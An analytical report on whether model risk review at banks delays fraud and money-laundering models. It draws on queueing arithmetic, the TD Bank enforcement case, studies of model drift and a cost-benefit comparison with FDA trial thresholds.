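| Validation | Independent reviewers test the model | Much of it, though a careful bank would still run many of the tests |
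| Correction | Developers fix what reviewers found | Little, if the faults are real |
| Vendor review | The bank asks a supplier about design, data and performance | Some, alongside separate guidance on suppliers |
| Procurement | Lawyers and buyers agree price, liability and security terms | Almost none |
| Technical release | Engineers connect the model to live payments | Almost none |

Time spent correcting a model is easy to misclassify as review delay. If reviewers find that the model wrongly flags customers who move house and the developers spend five weeks fixing it, the bank may log those weeks as "model risk delay". But the fault was in the model, and without a review the bank would have learned about it from customer complaints. The delay is wasteful only if the finding was trivial, such as a missing signature or a badly formatted chart.

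Fixing problems found in review can also interrupt a model already in use. ProSight found that at 68% of banks, periodic reviews sometimes lead to a new validation, and 40% of respondents said their bank would pause a model after a severe enough finding until someone fixed the problem. If a credit model is paused, staff may make decisions by hand for a while. Pausing a fraud model means going back to an older version or to fixed rules while attacks continue.

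Vendor review may be the least predictable stage. About 88% of the banks in ProSight's survey outsource some of their model work, but only 2% of respondents said vendors do very or extremely well at describing the parts of their models that outsiders can't see. Almost half said at most a tenth of their vendors supply evidence of an independent validation. When a vendor's documents fall short, 84% of banks ask for more, and each request starts another wait the bank does not control.

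Vendors have little reason to hurry. ProSight found that 96% of banks had not ended any vendor relationship over model risk failings in the previous three years. The Consumer Bankers Association blames unequal market power, particularly when a community or mid-size bank buys from a large AI company. It asked regulators to press vendors to be more open, which it expects would speed up the checks. Its complaint is partly about the guidance, which tells banks to ask for the information, and partly about vendors who won't provide it. Relaxing the guidance would not make those vendors more open.

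The stages also overlap, so the total time is shorter than the sum of their lengths. Suppose the bank buys its new fraud model, and validation takes six weeks while a security check on the supplier takes ten, both starting on the same day. Abolishing validation would save no time, but cutting the security check to six weeks would save four weeks. To work out how much delay its model reviews cause, a bank has to find out which task the others were waiting for.

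An article from GARP, the Global Association of Risk Professionals, points out that under the guidance, a bank proposing a new model has to take it through the whole approval process, while a bank that relies on human judgement faces much lighter requirements. The article argues that this discourages useful models. If so, some tools are delayed indefinitely because nobody starts building them, and a breakdown of project time would not show that delay. The argument applies best to a bank with no model for a task, and less well to fraud teams, who usually have an old model and losses that give them a reason to replace it.

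### How a queue turns days into months

The waiting stage can be far longer than the review itself. The following example is illustrative and uses the simplest model in queueing theory. One team reviews one model at a time, in the order that requests arrive. Requests arrive at random, and reviews vary randomly in length (technically, both the gaps between requests and the review times follow an exponential distribution). A team that is never idle can finish 100 reviews a year, so the average review takes 3.65 days. In the long run, the mean time from submission to completion, in years, is

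1 ÷ (reviews the team can finish in a year − reviews that arrive in a year)

| Reviews arriving per year | Mean time to completion | Average number waiting or under review |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 7 days | 1 |
| 90 | 37 days | 9 |
| 95 | 73 days | 19 |
| 98 | 183 days | 49 |

Increasing requests from 90 to 98 a year adds about 9% to the workload but makes the delay five times as long, because the team can't save idle time for later. When several requests arrive together, the team falls behind, and it catches up only during quiet spells. It has spare time for about ten more reviews a year at 90 requests, but only two at 98. Above 100 requests, the formula no longer applies because the backlog grows without limit.

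A proper review of a fraud model at a real bank surely takes more than the four days assumed here, and most large banks have several reviewers working in parallel. Having more reviewers softens the effect, but waits still climb steeply as spare capacity runs out. The six-month figure is a long-run average, and a team that started with an empty queue and received 98 requests a year would take many years to reach it. No public data show how close real teams are to full capacity, so the example explains how a delay of months could happen but is not evidence that it does.

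It also suggests that small changes could shorten the delay. Dropping eight unimportant reviews out of 98 would cut the mean time from six months to 37 days, and so would hiring enough staff to finish 108 reviews a year. The banks' complaint about low-risk models is therefore stronger than it first appears. A lighter process for a tool that forecasts call centre queues doesn't shorten the validation of a fraud model, but it can let that validation start months earlier.

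The 2011 guidance partly caused the crowding. More than half of the banks in ProSight's survey reviewed even their lower-tier models every twelve months, in line with that guidance. The 2026 guidance lets them use that time for other work.

The guidance doesn't require banks to review models in the order they arrive, though. Suppose ten of the 98 requests each year are for urgent defensive models, and the team starts each one as soon as it finishes its current job. Those ten would take about eight days on average, and the other 88 would take about 202 days, up from 183. A bank whose fraud model waits five months behind call centre forecasts could therefore remove most of the delay itself by reordering its queue.

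### TD Bank's monitoring system

TD Bank's US business failed to update its transaction monitoring for nearly nine years, mostly for reasons that had little to do with slow model review. It pleaded guilty in October 2024 to offences including conspiracy to launder money. According to the agreed facts in the Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, the bank added no new scenarios, the rules that flag suspicious transactions for an analyst, from at least 2014 until late 2022. Over that period it removed at least nine scenarios and made no substantive changes to the settings of existing ones.

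Between January 2018 and April 2024, TD's automated system did not monitor 92% of the bank's transactions by number, or 74% by value. These transactions totaled about $18.3 trillion, and some were low-risk. Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank's accounts. One launderer, who had tried many banks, told investigators that TD had by far the most permissive policies.

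Cost comes up repeatedly in the agreed facts. Executives enforced what they called a "flat cost paradigm", under which no department's budget was to grow from year to year. Spending on US anti-money-laundering work was lower in the 2021 financial year than in 2018, although the bank's profits rose by about 26% over that period. In August 2019 several executives looked for projects to postpone and chose one to develop new scenarios, because it would mean "new data and a lot of work effort". The bank never completed it. A project to monitor high-risk customers more closely, which the OCC had asked for in 2015, stopped in 2016 for lack of resources and again in 2017, partly because of cost.

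Technology was a second cause. The bank's chief anti-money-laundering officer blamed old systems for the lack of new scenarios, and a consultant in 2021 also found technical barriers to adding them. Prosecutors replied that the bank had also not set up effective manual checks in the meantime. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that enforces the Bank Secrecy Act, ordered a review of the bank's data governance to find the root causes of the gaps. Approving a monitoring model faster doesn't help it catch transactions that never reach it.

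One detail does suggest that testing was slow. A consultant reported in 2018 that the bank's required tests of its scenarios took twice as long as the industry average, though the statement of facts doesn't give that average. But the bank had effectively stopped testing its alert thresholds by the start of that year, citing competing priorities and limited resources. From 2018 to 2022 it ran such tests on one of roughly 40 scenarios. An understaffed team will test slowly, so the effects of slow tests and a tight budget are hard to separate.

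In some ways TD had too little model review. In August 2020 it added Zelle, a service for sending money between individuals, to two existing scenarios designed for wire transfers. The scenarios flagged personal customers who received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days. But the bank capped a customer's Zelle activity at $10,000 in any 30 days, so customers could practically never reach these thresholds through Zelle. An independent validator who compared the thresholds with the cap would have spotted this quickly. The bank's own auditors found in 2020 that many scenario reviews had been outstanding since 2017.

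The Justice Department imposed a $1.43 billion criminal penalty and a $452.4 million forfeiture on TD for these failures, and FinCEN imposed a $1.3 billion civil penalty (ABA Banking Journal, 2024). TD admitted the facts in its plea agreement with the Justice Department but neither admitted nor denied the other agencies' allegations.

The TD case is probably relevant to model review, even though TD's scenarios were fixed rules, which a narrow definition of a model might exclude. According to *Managing Bank Model Risk in the Age of AI*, a guide by the consultancy Capco, regulators told banks to treat critical tools as models even when they did not technically meet the definition. The standard example was rules-based systems for detecting money laundering, which most banks now list as models.

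A newer case looks similar. In October 2026 the OCC fined Bank of America $750 million, the regulator's largest penalty ever, after finding that the bank's system had failed to properly monitor trillions of dollars of transactions. The bank had known for years that it was not passing suspicious activity to investigators, according to *OCC Hits Bank of America With Record $750 Million Penalty* (2026). The OCC blamed a lack of skills and training, weak internal audit and a failure to make compliance a priority. In FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), the bank admitted violations from 2018 to mid-2025. Penalties from the Treasury's agencies totaled more than $1.21 billion, according to *U.S. Treasury Announces Record Enforcement Actions Against Bank of America*.

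Both cases show that neglect can keep a bank's defences out of date for far longer than nine months. They can't show how often neglect causes delay compared with slow review, because enforcement records are a biased sample. Agencies fine banks for failing to monitor their customers, and prosecutors who have found that a bank kept its budget flat have little reason to check how long validation took. A bank whose better fraud model waited five months for a reviewer would probably never appear in a consent order.

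## How fast do attackers adapt?

Suppose the hypothetical bank's new fraud model waits five months for a reviewer. If thieves still use the same methods by then, the model will work about as well as it did in testing, and the bank will have lost only what the model would have stopped in the meantime. If thieves change their methods every few weeks, the model may be out of date before anyone approves it.

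People who want faster approval often cite the speed of attacks, which can mean that a single attack takes minutes, that criminals get around a new defence within weeks, or that they exploit a newly found software flaw within days. The length of a single attack determines how fast a defence must react, but has little bearing on how often the bank must update it. An account takeover might take 20 minutes from login to the last transfer. A three-year-old model that scores payments in a tenth of a second can still stop it, provided takeovers look much as they did three years ago.

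### How long one attack takes

*AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise* (Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues, 2026), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, compares the speed of traditional wire fraud and deepfake fraud. In traditional wire fraud, thieves built trust by email, and the transfers typically took place over two to three days. Deepfake fraud, in which criminals impersonate someone with AI-generated video or speech, often finishes in under 90 minutes. In some cases the victim sent money 10 to 30 minutes after the first contact. The article concludes that slow reaction is now a bigger weakness than inaccurate models, and proposes deliberately delaying risky payments.

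For these timings, the article's footnote cites a survey of detection techniques, *Exploring autonomous methods for deepfake detection* (Sunil, Mer and colleagues, 2025), and a Deloitte forecast of losses from AI-enabled fraud. Neither contains a timing for either kind of fraud. The contrast is plausible, since a live call leaves less time for doubt than a week of emails, but the numbers are best treated as unsourced estimates.

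The fraud in the article's opening example took much longer than 90 minutes. In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of a multinational company, identified by Dezeen as the engineering firm Arup, joined a video call on which every other participant was fake. The first message arrived in mid-January, according to the South China Morning Post's *‘Everyone looked real’*. The Standard's *200m lost following CFOs order in meeting* reported that the employee then made 15 transfers to five accounts within a week and discovered the fraud about a week after that. A bank that noticed the pattern on the second day could have stopped many of the transfers.

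The article also gets the sum wrong. It puts the loss at nearly 25 million Hong Kong dollars, or US$3.2 million, although the CNN headline in its own footnote gives $25 million. Police told reporters that the company had lost HK$200 million, about US$25.6 million. (Sunil and colleagues have a third version, $39 million in 2023.)

The article also misreports a survey figure. Jagtiani and colleagues write that 79% of financial institutions worldwide were victims of attempted or actual payments fraud in 2024. But the Association for Financial Professionals (2025) surveyed 521 corporate practitioners from a broad range of industries, so the 79% describes companies that make payments, most of which are banks' customers rather than banks.

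Computer intrusions can be faster still. VentureBeat's *$25 million deepfake that human review, MFA and liveness detection all missed* cites a 2026 industry report in which criminals took 29 minutes on average, and 27 seconds at the fastest, to move from the first machine they entered to others. A committee can't meet within 27 seconds, so the bank has to decide in advance what its software may do alone. But these times don't show how fast attackers adapt, because an intruder who moves quickly may be using a technique that is years old.

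### How fast models lose accuracy

There is little direct evidence on how soon criminals respond to a new defence, and the two accounts here are judgements from experience. *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2018), which draws on Microsoft's work with online merchants, says that as soon as a merchant changes its strategy, fraudsters may find another weakness or turn to another target. It illustrates the decline of an unchanged model with a curve for one unnamed business, but the curve gives no usable rate. Maheshwari, the Flagstar validator, told ProSight that criminals may be systematically exploiting a threshold set 12 months ago.

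Researchers can measure something related by training a model on old data and testing it, unchanged, on later data. Such tests probably understate the problem in one respect, because the criminals in the data were reacting to whatever system guarded the payments at the time and could not probe the model being tested.

In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) ran a test of this kind on a public set of payments. Ozechi trained models on the earliest 60% and tested them on the rest, split into four consecutive blocks of 59,054 payments each. One model, an isolation forest, flags unusual payments without using fraud labels. Between the first block and the last, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by 24%, and a measure of precision across all levels of recall fell by 46%. A second model, trained on confirmed fraud, showed no statistically significant loss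 in any block.

The first model's decline may have had little to do with thieves changing their methods. Between 54% and 70% of the inputs had shifted in each block, but Ozechi found no sign that the link between those inputs and fraud had changed. A model that flags unusual payments can become less accurate when ordinary customers change their habits. Fraud was also rarer in the last block than in the first, which lowers both measures even if the model is just as good at detecting it. Retraining helped a little, raising the F1 score by 6% to 10%. Each block contains a fixed number of payments, so the losses can't be converted into a monthly rate.

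Malware gives clearer rates, since its writers also try to evade detection and researchers have large collections of dated samples. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) trained a detector on the first three months of a 14-month collection and tested it on each later month. In the last two months, it caught 96.2% of malware, while a version retrained every month caught 99.5%, so the unchanged detector missed more than seven times as much. Most of the problem came from new families of malware, which grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's samples. The detector caught 70% to 96% of these, depending on the month, compared with 97% to 99% of malware from known families.

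*Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions* (2024) reports a much steeper fall in a test on 2018 data. Detectors trained in July and early August caught only 60% to 75% of malware by October, while those trained in September caught more than 95%. If a bank had trained a detector in July and spent three months reviewing it, the detector would have missed at least a quarter of malware on its first day of use. The two tests used different data and detectors, so neither gives a general rate of decay for malware detectors, let alone for fraud models.

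Detectors for malicious web domains, which criminals can register and abandon cheaply, have a shorter useful life. *MANTIS* (2025) describes a detector whose precision stayed, on average, within three percentage points of its original level for three weeks. The decline became noticeable after 14 days, and the paper recommends retraining at least every two weeks.

ROC-AUC, a common summary measure, can hide this kind of decay. It measures how well a model ranks bad cases above good ones, whatever threshold the bank uses. In the 14-month malware test, it never dropped below 0.9986, where 1 is perfect. But the researchers had set a threshold meant to flag 0.1% of harmless files, and in two of the months it flagged 0.35% and 0.62%, so staff would have faced several times more false alarms than intended. Ozechi also used ROC-AUC to judge the model trained on confirmed fraud, so a bank running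 that model with a fixed threshold could have had problems that the test didn't detect.

A bank can often correct a threshold within days, which may restore much of the lost performance while reviewers examine a replacement model. But a new threshold won't help much against a new malware family that the detector scores as harmless.

### How label delay hides the loss

A bank can't run these tests on last week's payments, because it doesn't yet know which were fraudulent. Suppose the hypothetical bank suffers 100 attempted thefts a day (all figures here are invented). Its model flags 60, and analysts confirm them within hours. The bank learns of the other 40 only when customers complain, a fifth within a week, half within two weeks and all within two months. Then thieves change their method, and the model flags only 45 of the 100. The table shows the recall the bank would calculate for one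 day's payments at different times afterwards.

| When the bank calculates recall | Before thieves change method | After thieves change method |
|---|---:|---:|
| One week later | 88% | 80% |
| Two weeks later | 75% | 62% |
| Two months later | 60% | 45% |

A manager who knows that the model's long-run recall is 60% and then sees 80% for last week may conclude that the model has improved. The figure is high only because most of the missed thefts have not been reported yet. Comparing figures of the same age is better, but after one week it shows a drop of 8 percentage points when the true drop is 15. That smaller drop is based on 11 complaints about a day's payments instead of the usual 8, a difference that could easily be chance.

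Mao and colleagues saw this effect in real data. Analysts' decisions came back within minutes or hours, but chargebacks, the refunds that cardholders claim through their banks, could take weeks or months, so the measured fraud rate for recent payments was always too low. Amekoe, Lebbah and colleagues (2024) explain in *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* that genuine payments take even longer to confirm, because a bank usually treats a payment as genuine only once a fixed period has passed without a complaint.

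Card fraud is still one of the quicker fields for learning outcomes. Insurers can wait months or years to learn whether a claim was fraudulent, according to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), and lenders wait one to three years to see whether a consumer loan defaults.

Delayed labels also slow repair. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) describes an experiment on artificial data in which the correct answers changed abruptly several times. With immediate labels, the software detected each change almost at once. With delayed labels, accuracy stayed below that of a coin toss (50%) for longer, because the model was still applying a rule that no longer held.

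Banks can look for warning signs before the labels arrive, but each method has a weakness. One estimates accuracy from the model's own confidence scores. For example, if the model gives 100 payments a 30% chance of fraud each, about 30 should turn out to be fraudulent. This works only while the scores are right, and drift tends to make them wrong. Another method watches for changes in the inputs. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) developed a version at American Express, and they stress in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* how hard it is to avoid false alarms in very large datasets. In Ozechi's data, most inputs shifted in every block while the pattern of fraud did not change, so an alarm based on inputs alone could have gone off four times needlessly. Each alarm might lead to retraining, and each retrained model might have to wait for review.

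Amekoe and colleagues, some of whom work at the French banking group BPCE, compared fraud models that learn from each payment as soon as its label arrives with models that developers retrain in batches. They used artificial data and about 6.5 million real bank transfers, with delayed labels, and the continuously learning models performed no better. A bank that retrains in batches therefore gives up little accuracy, and reviewers can inspect each version before it goes live.

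### How soon attackers exploit a software flaw

When researchers or vendors disclose a software flaw, it normally gets an entry in a public catalogue called CVE. The security firm VulnCheck keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Its *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the median time from a flaw's publication in the catalogue to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. But attackers exploited a smaller share of these flaws on or before the day of publication, about 23% compared with 29% in 2025.

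Not all of those early cases are "zero-days", flaws that attackers use before defenders know about them. Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine (*Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*) that sometimes a vendor publishes a warning, attackers then use the flaw, and the CVE entry follows. A bank that waited for the CVE entry in such a case missed the earlier warning.

The 80-day median applies only to flaws that attackers have exploited, and they exploit very few. VulnCheck counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, or 1.4% of the number published in that period. That ratio was 1.9% a year earlier and 2.7% in late 2023. It fell because the number of published flaws rose 45% from the previous six months, while the number of newly exploited ones rose only 10%.

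The number of exploited flaws is still rising. At the pace of the first half, attackers would start using about 990 flaws in 2026, up from the 884 that VulnCheck's *2026 State of Exploitation* (2026) counted for 2025. The share of flaws exploited may also rise later, because attackers often start using a flaw months or years after its publication, and most of the 2026 flaws are new. Early exploitation is a better guide to speed. By Garrity's count, attackers used roughly 200 of the flaws published in the first half of 2026 within 31 days of publication, in line with 2024 and 2025 despite the large increase in new flaws.

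Flaws found with AI don't look unusually dangerous. Attackers had used 14 (1.3%) of the 1,061 flaws that Garrity could attribute to AI-assisted discovery. Most of these discoveries are recent, so the figure is provisional.

Rapid7 (2026), which sells security monitoring, describes the trend in more alarming terms. It announced in March that attackers now exploit flaws within days of disclosure, leaving defenders little of the time they once had to prepare. It found that the number of exploited flaws rated high or critical had more than doubled in 2025. But in the second quarter of 2026, Rapid7 counted 8,539 new flaws with those ratings, twice as many as a year earlier, while the number of newly exploited ones held at about 40. Both firms' figures are consistent with attackers exploiting a small number of useful flaws very quickly and ignoring most of the rest.

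Defenders, meanwhile, are patching more slowly. In Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches, the median time to apply a patch rose from 32 days to 43, and 31% of breaches began with an exploited flaw, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). A bank that speeds up every patch equally will spend most of its effort on flaws nobody attacks. The US cybersecurity agency CISA instead recommends ranking flaws by risk and fixing the worst in as little as three days. Its criteria include evidence of exploitation, exposure to the internet, and whether attackers can automate the attack.

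Garrity lists security tools, developer tools and device management software among the kinds of product that attackers exploited fastest in early 2026. Attackers have also begun to exploit flaws in AI products, including agents. A bank that installs a defensive AI tool should therefore expect to patch it quickly.

### Where attackers change slowly

Criminals keep using a method as long as it makes money. Paper checks were the payment method that fraudsters targeted most in 2025, according to a survey of 465 US treasury staff by the Association for Financial Professionals (2026). Of the respondents, 58% named checks and 25% named wire transfers. Checks also came first in the previous year's survey, at 63%. Check thieves vary their techniques, but a bank that deploys a check-fraud model a few months late will probably still have check fraud to detect.

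Some models also degrade slowly. *Tree Boosting Methods for Balanced and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) tested a risk-assessment model on five successive sets of later cases. Inspectors in that field said new patterns appeared from time to time, but the unchanged model averaged an F1 score of 0.87, the same as models retrained before each set. Its score fell slightly on the last two sets. In the 2026 malware research, a second detector lost almost no performance over four months.

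Fraudsters also occasionally retry old methods to see whether the defences still catch them, as *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* notes. A bank that retrains its model only on the last few weeks of data may catch current fraud but miss older methods it used to catch. Reviewers can check for this fairly quickly by running each new version on a stored set of past attacks.

The table shows what these findings suggest for different defences. The last column is a judgement, so a bank with good records of its own missed cases should rely on those records first.

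| Defence | Evidence on how fast it goes out of date | Reasonable pace of updates |
|---|---|---|
| Patch for an exposed flaw that attackers are using | 23% of newly exploited flaws were in use by the day of publication | Days |
| Malicious-domain detector | Precision slips noticeably after two weeks | Every two weeks |
| Malware detector | Almost no loss in four months in one test, but 25% to 40% of malware missed within about three months in another | Monthly |
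| Payment fraud model | Large loss for a model that flags unusual payments, no clear loss for one trained on confirmed fraud | Threshold checks every week or two, retraining when confirmed misses rise |
| Check fraud model | The main target stays the same from year to year | Normal review timetable |
| Money-laundering model | No good measurements | Unknown, so regular manual checks of cases below the alert threshold |

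The money-laundering row is the least satisfactory. Laundering schemes are slow, but a launderer who learns the alert threshold can adapt the next day. These models show no measured drift, mostly because there are no confirmed cases to measure it with.

For payment fraud, the evidence for quick routine updates is stronger than the evidence for rushing a completely new model into use. A nine-month wait would be serious for a detector like the one trained in July 2018. Ozechi's results suggest that a replacement model trained on confirmed fraud might still work well after a wait, but the bank would go without its extra protection in the meantime.

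## When does delay cost more than review saves?

A longer review is worth the wait if it prevents more harm than the bank suffers while the better model sits unused. The harm prevented is the chance that the model has a serious defect, times the extra chance that the longer review finds it, times the harm the defect would cause. The harm from waiting is what the new model would have prevented each day, added up over the delay. A bank can estimate the harm from waiting fairly well from its own tests, but its estimate of the harm prevented is mostly guesswork. The bank can therefore work out how much harm a defect would have to cause to justify the wait, and then judge whether such a defect is plausible.

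### What a day of delay costs

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose the hypothetical bank handles a million payments a day. At the error rates given earlier, its new fraud model stops 150 more thefts a day than the old one and wrongly flags 2,000 more genuine payments. If a theft costs $1,500 on average and a wrong flag costs $12.50 in analysts' time and lost goodwill, the new model saves $225,000 − $25,000 = $200,000 a day. Call this amount b. It depends heavily on the cost of a wrong flag. At $112.50 each, the new model would save nothing, so delaying it would cost nothing.

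The advantage shrinks as fraud changes. Suppose it halves every h = 180 days, a decay rate of k = ln 2 / h, or about 0.39% a day. The 180 days are a guess, since the public tests of fraud models give no monthly rate. The cost of waiting also depends on when the decay starts.

It may start on the day the developers finish the model. Customers change their habits and thieves adapt to other banks' defences whether or not this bank uses its new model. The bank then loses the model's first d days of savings, which are its best:

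cost of a delay of d days = (b/k)(1 − e^(−kd))

Alternatively, the model may keep its full advantage until attackers meet it and start looking for ways around it. A delay then moves the whole decline to a later date. If the bank plans to replace the model on day T in any case, the delay only cuts off the end of the model's life, when it saves least:

cost of a delay of d days = (b/k)(e^(−k(T−d)) − e^(−kT))

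With T = 720 days, a 30-day review costs about $5.7 million under the first assumption and $0.4 million under the second. A 270-day review, the longest delay the Bank Policy Institute reported, costs $33.6 million (69% of what the model could have saved in two years) under the first assumption and $5.9 million (12%) under the second.

Most models probably fall between the two. A model that looks for unusual spending will lose accuracy even before it is deployed, because ordinary spending changes. A model that relies on a signal thieves haven't noticed yet, such as how a customer types a password, will lose accuracy mainly after it is deployed. The drift tests described earlier measure only the first kind of decay. The second formula is also sensitive to T. If the bank would replace the model after 360 days instead of 720, the 270-day review would cost $23.7 million, four times as much.

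Under the first assumption, a given delay costs less in dollars when attackers adapt faster, although people often argue that fast adaptation makes delay more expensive. If the model's advantage never decayed, it would keep saving $200,000 every day, and a 270-day wait would cost $54 million instead of $33.6 million. Faster adaptation increases the share of the model's value that a delay wastes, but it also reduces the total value.

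### What the longer review has to prevent

Suppose 5% of new models have a serious defect, and a 30-day review catches 60% of these while a 270-day review catches 80%. Out of 100 models, five are defective. The short review catches three and the long one catches four. If the bank uses the long review, it delays all 100 models by another 240 days to catch one more defective model.

| | Decay from the day the model is built | Decay once attackers meet it |
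|---|---:|---:|
| Cost of a 30-day review | $5.7 million | $0.4 million |
| Cost of a 270-day review | $33.6 million | $5.9 million |
| Defect cost above which the long review beats the short one | $2.8 billion | $550 million |
| The same, for an upgrade worth $5,000 a day | $70 million | $14 million |

For comparison, TD Bank's penalties came to roughly $3 billion, after almost nine years of neglect. A defect in one fraud model would rarely cost that much, especially if the bank could switch back to the old model within hours. A $70 million defect is easier to imagine, since a large bank might wrongly freeze thousands of accounts for several weeks, then pay compensation and a fine. So the long review is probably a mistake for the important upgrade and could be right for the minor one, but banks' materiality ratings tend to send important upgrades to long review and spare minor ones.

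The short review is much easier to justify. Compared with no review, it is worthwhile if a defect costs more than about $190 million under the first assumption or $13 million under the second. For the $5,000 upgrade, those thresholds fall to $4.7 million and about $330,000.

These results depend on invented detection rates, but the thresholds for the important upgrade stay high under quite different assumptions. The $2.8 billion threshold would fall to about $700 million if 20% of models were defective instead of 5%, or to $1.6 billion if the long review caught 95% of defects instead of 80%.

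A reviewer who wants more time can also consider the cost of just the next day. On day 30, one more day costs about $178,000 if the model has been ageing since the developers finished it, and $14,000 if it ages only in use. By day 270, it costs $71,000 or $35,000. Under the first assumption, most of the damage from a long review happens early, so a bank that has already waited eight months gains relatively little by skipping the final check.

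### What the sum leaves out

The sum counts only the bank's money, but customers bear some of the harm. US banks generally have to refund consumers for unauthorised electronic transfers, but people tricked into sending money to a scammer often bear the loss themselves. A bank that counted only its own losses would set b too low for a model that detects scams. It would also undercount the harm from false positives, since $12.50 doesn't cover the harm to someone whose card fails at a petrol station at night. The people who gain from a new model are also often not the people it harms.

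From society's point of view, b may also be too high. Some thieves who fail at one bank will try another, so part of what the first bank saves is lost elsewhere.

Defects can spread in a similar way. If 40 banks buy the same fraud model from one supplier, a thief who finds a gap in it can exploit it at all 40. Each bank counts only its own losses when it decides how much review is worthwhile, which is a reason to review a shared model more thoroughly than any one bank would choose to. One good review that all the banks could see would be cheaper than 40 separate ones.

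Some errors are also hard to undo. A bank can restore a declined card the same day, but it can't recall customer data that an AI agent has sent to a stranger. In an expected-value calculation, a 1% chance of losing $5 billion equals a certain loss of $50 million, although only the first could ruin the bank. Where a model could do permanent or ruinous harm, the bank should accept a longer delay than expected value alone would justify.

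Waiting can also produce information, but that information is valuable only if it could change the decision. After two months, the bank will know which of today's payments were fraudulent and can compare the two models on them. With a money-laundering model, the bank may never get such confirmation. It can learn some facts, such as how thieves respond to the new model, only after it starts using the model.

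The quality of the old defence may matter most. Suppose thieves learn to evade the old model while the new one awaits review, and the old model's recall falls from 60% to 45%. If the new model's recall stays at 75%, b rises from $200,000 to $425,000 a day, so fast-moving attackers make delay more expensive in this case. Conversely, if the fraud team can recover half the gap by adjusting the old model's threshold, it roughly halves the cost of waiting.

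### How the same sum works for drugs

Drug regulators weigh the same two errors, and researchers have studied their choices for decades. If the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a useless drug, a type I error, patients suffer side effects for no benefit. If it rejects a drug that works, a type II error, patients go without treatment. A single trial usually allows a useless drug at most a 2.5% chance of passing by luck.

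Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated which limit would minimise the expected harm to patients for each of 25 deadly diseases. An earlier version of the paper, by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), sets out the method in full. Each patient who takes a useless drug suffers a harm c₁, and each patient who misses an effective one suffers a harm c₂. If N people have the disease and the trial gives the drug to n patients and a placebo to another n, the expected harm is

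P(useless) × [N c₁ × P(approve) + n c₁] + P(effective) × [N c₂ × P(reject) + γ n N c₂]

where the chances of approval and rejection are those for a useless and an effective drug respectively. The last term is the cost of delay. A larger trial takes longer, and everyone with the disease waits, so each unit increase in n adds a fraction γ = 0.00004 of the harm from never approving the drug at all.

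To estimate c₂, the economists used 2010 data on US deaths and disability to score each disease from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). They set c₁ at 0.07 for every drug, using the same kind of data on harm from medical treatment, and assumed a 50% chance that the drug works. The 2015 version gives these results:

| Disease | Severity (c₂) | Best type I limit | Patients per arm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
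| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 1,633 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The 2019 version has ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. By these figures, the usual 2.5% is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lax for prostate cancer.

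The column on trial size matters more for banks. A conventional trial with a 2.5% limit and a 90% chance of detecting an effective drug would need 1,345 patients per arm. The best trial for pancreatic cancer is only about a quarter smaller, but its limit is 11 times looser. Urgency therefore affects how much doubt the regulator should accept at the end more than how much testing to do. A bank that followed this example would run most of the usual tests on an urgent fraud model, then approve it despite findings that would delay a less urgent one.

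### Objections to the drug analysis

The results depend heavily on the assumed chance that the drug works. Montazerhodjat and Lo report that raising it from 50% to 60% moves the limit for pancreatic cancer from 27.9% to 51.2%, a level at which more than half of useless drugs would pass. *The Burden of the “False‐Negatives” in Clinical Development*, an analysis of missed effective drugs, assumes that 25% of treatments entering mid-stage trials work. With that figure, the economists' formulas give a limit of about 9% and a trial of about 1,500 patients per arm. Drugs that reach the final stage should have better odds, so 25% is probably too pessimistic. The analysis gives fairly strong support for a limit above 2.5% for pancreatic cancer, but very little for any particular number.

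The 2.5% comparison is also somewhat misleading, because the FDA has usually wanted two successful trials, or one with a much stronger result (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2023, *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science*). A useless drug has a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two trials at 2.5% each. By that standard, the FDA looks even stricter on pancreatic cancer and no longer looks lax on prostate cancer.

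Bates and colleagues raise a more serious problem. A looser limit changes which drugs companies submit. They estimate that final-stage trials cost $50 million. If an approved drug earns $1 billion, a company testing a drug it knows to be useless would collect $279 million on average under a 27.9% limit. Companies abandon an estimated 30,000 candidates for every drug that reaches final-stage trials, so they would have many to choose from. The chance that a drug works, assumed to be 50%, would then fall sharply.

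Their remedy bases the type I limit on what the company is willing to pay for a trial. A company that spends C on a trial in the hope of earning R must believe it has a reasonable chance of success. If companies are not losing money overall, the share of approved drugs that are useless is at most the type I limit times R/C. A limit of C/(4R) keeps that share below 25%. For a $1 billion drug, this gives a limit of 1.25%, which is much looser than requiring two trials at 2.5% each and much stricter than 27.9%.

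*Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) also models companies' incentives. For a cancer drug with about $5 billion in revenue, it finds that making the threshold stricter than a level between 10% and 20% doesn't improve results, because strict thresholds discourage companies from testing effective drugs with low revenue. The rule from Bates and colleagues would set the threshold at 0.25% for the same revenue. The papers probably differ mostly because they count different harms, and the gap is wide enough that neither number should guide policy on its own.

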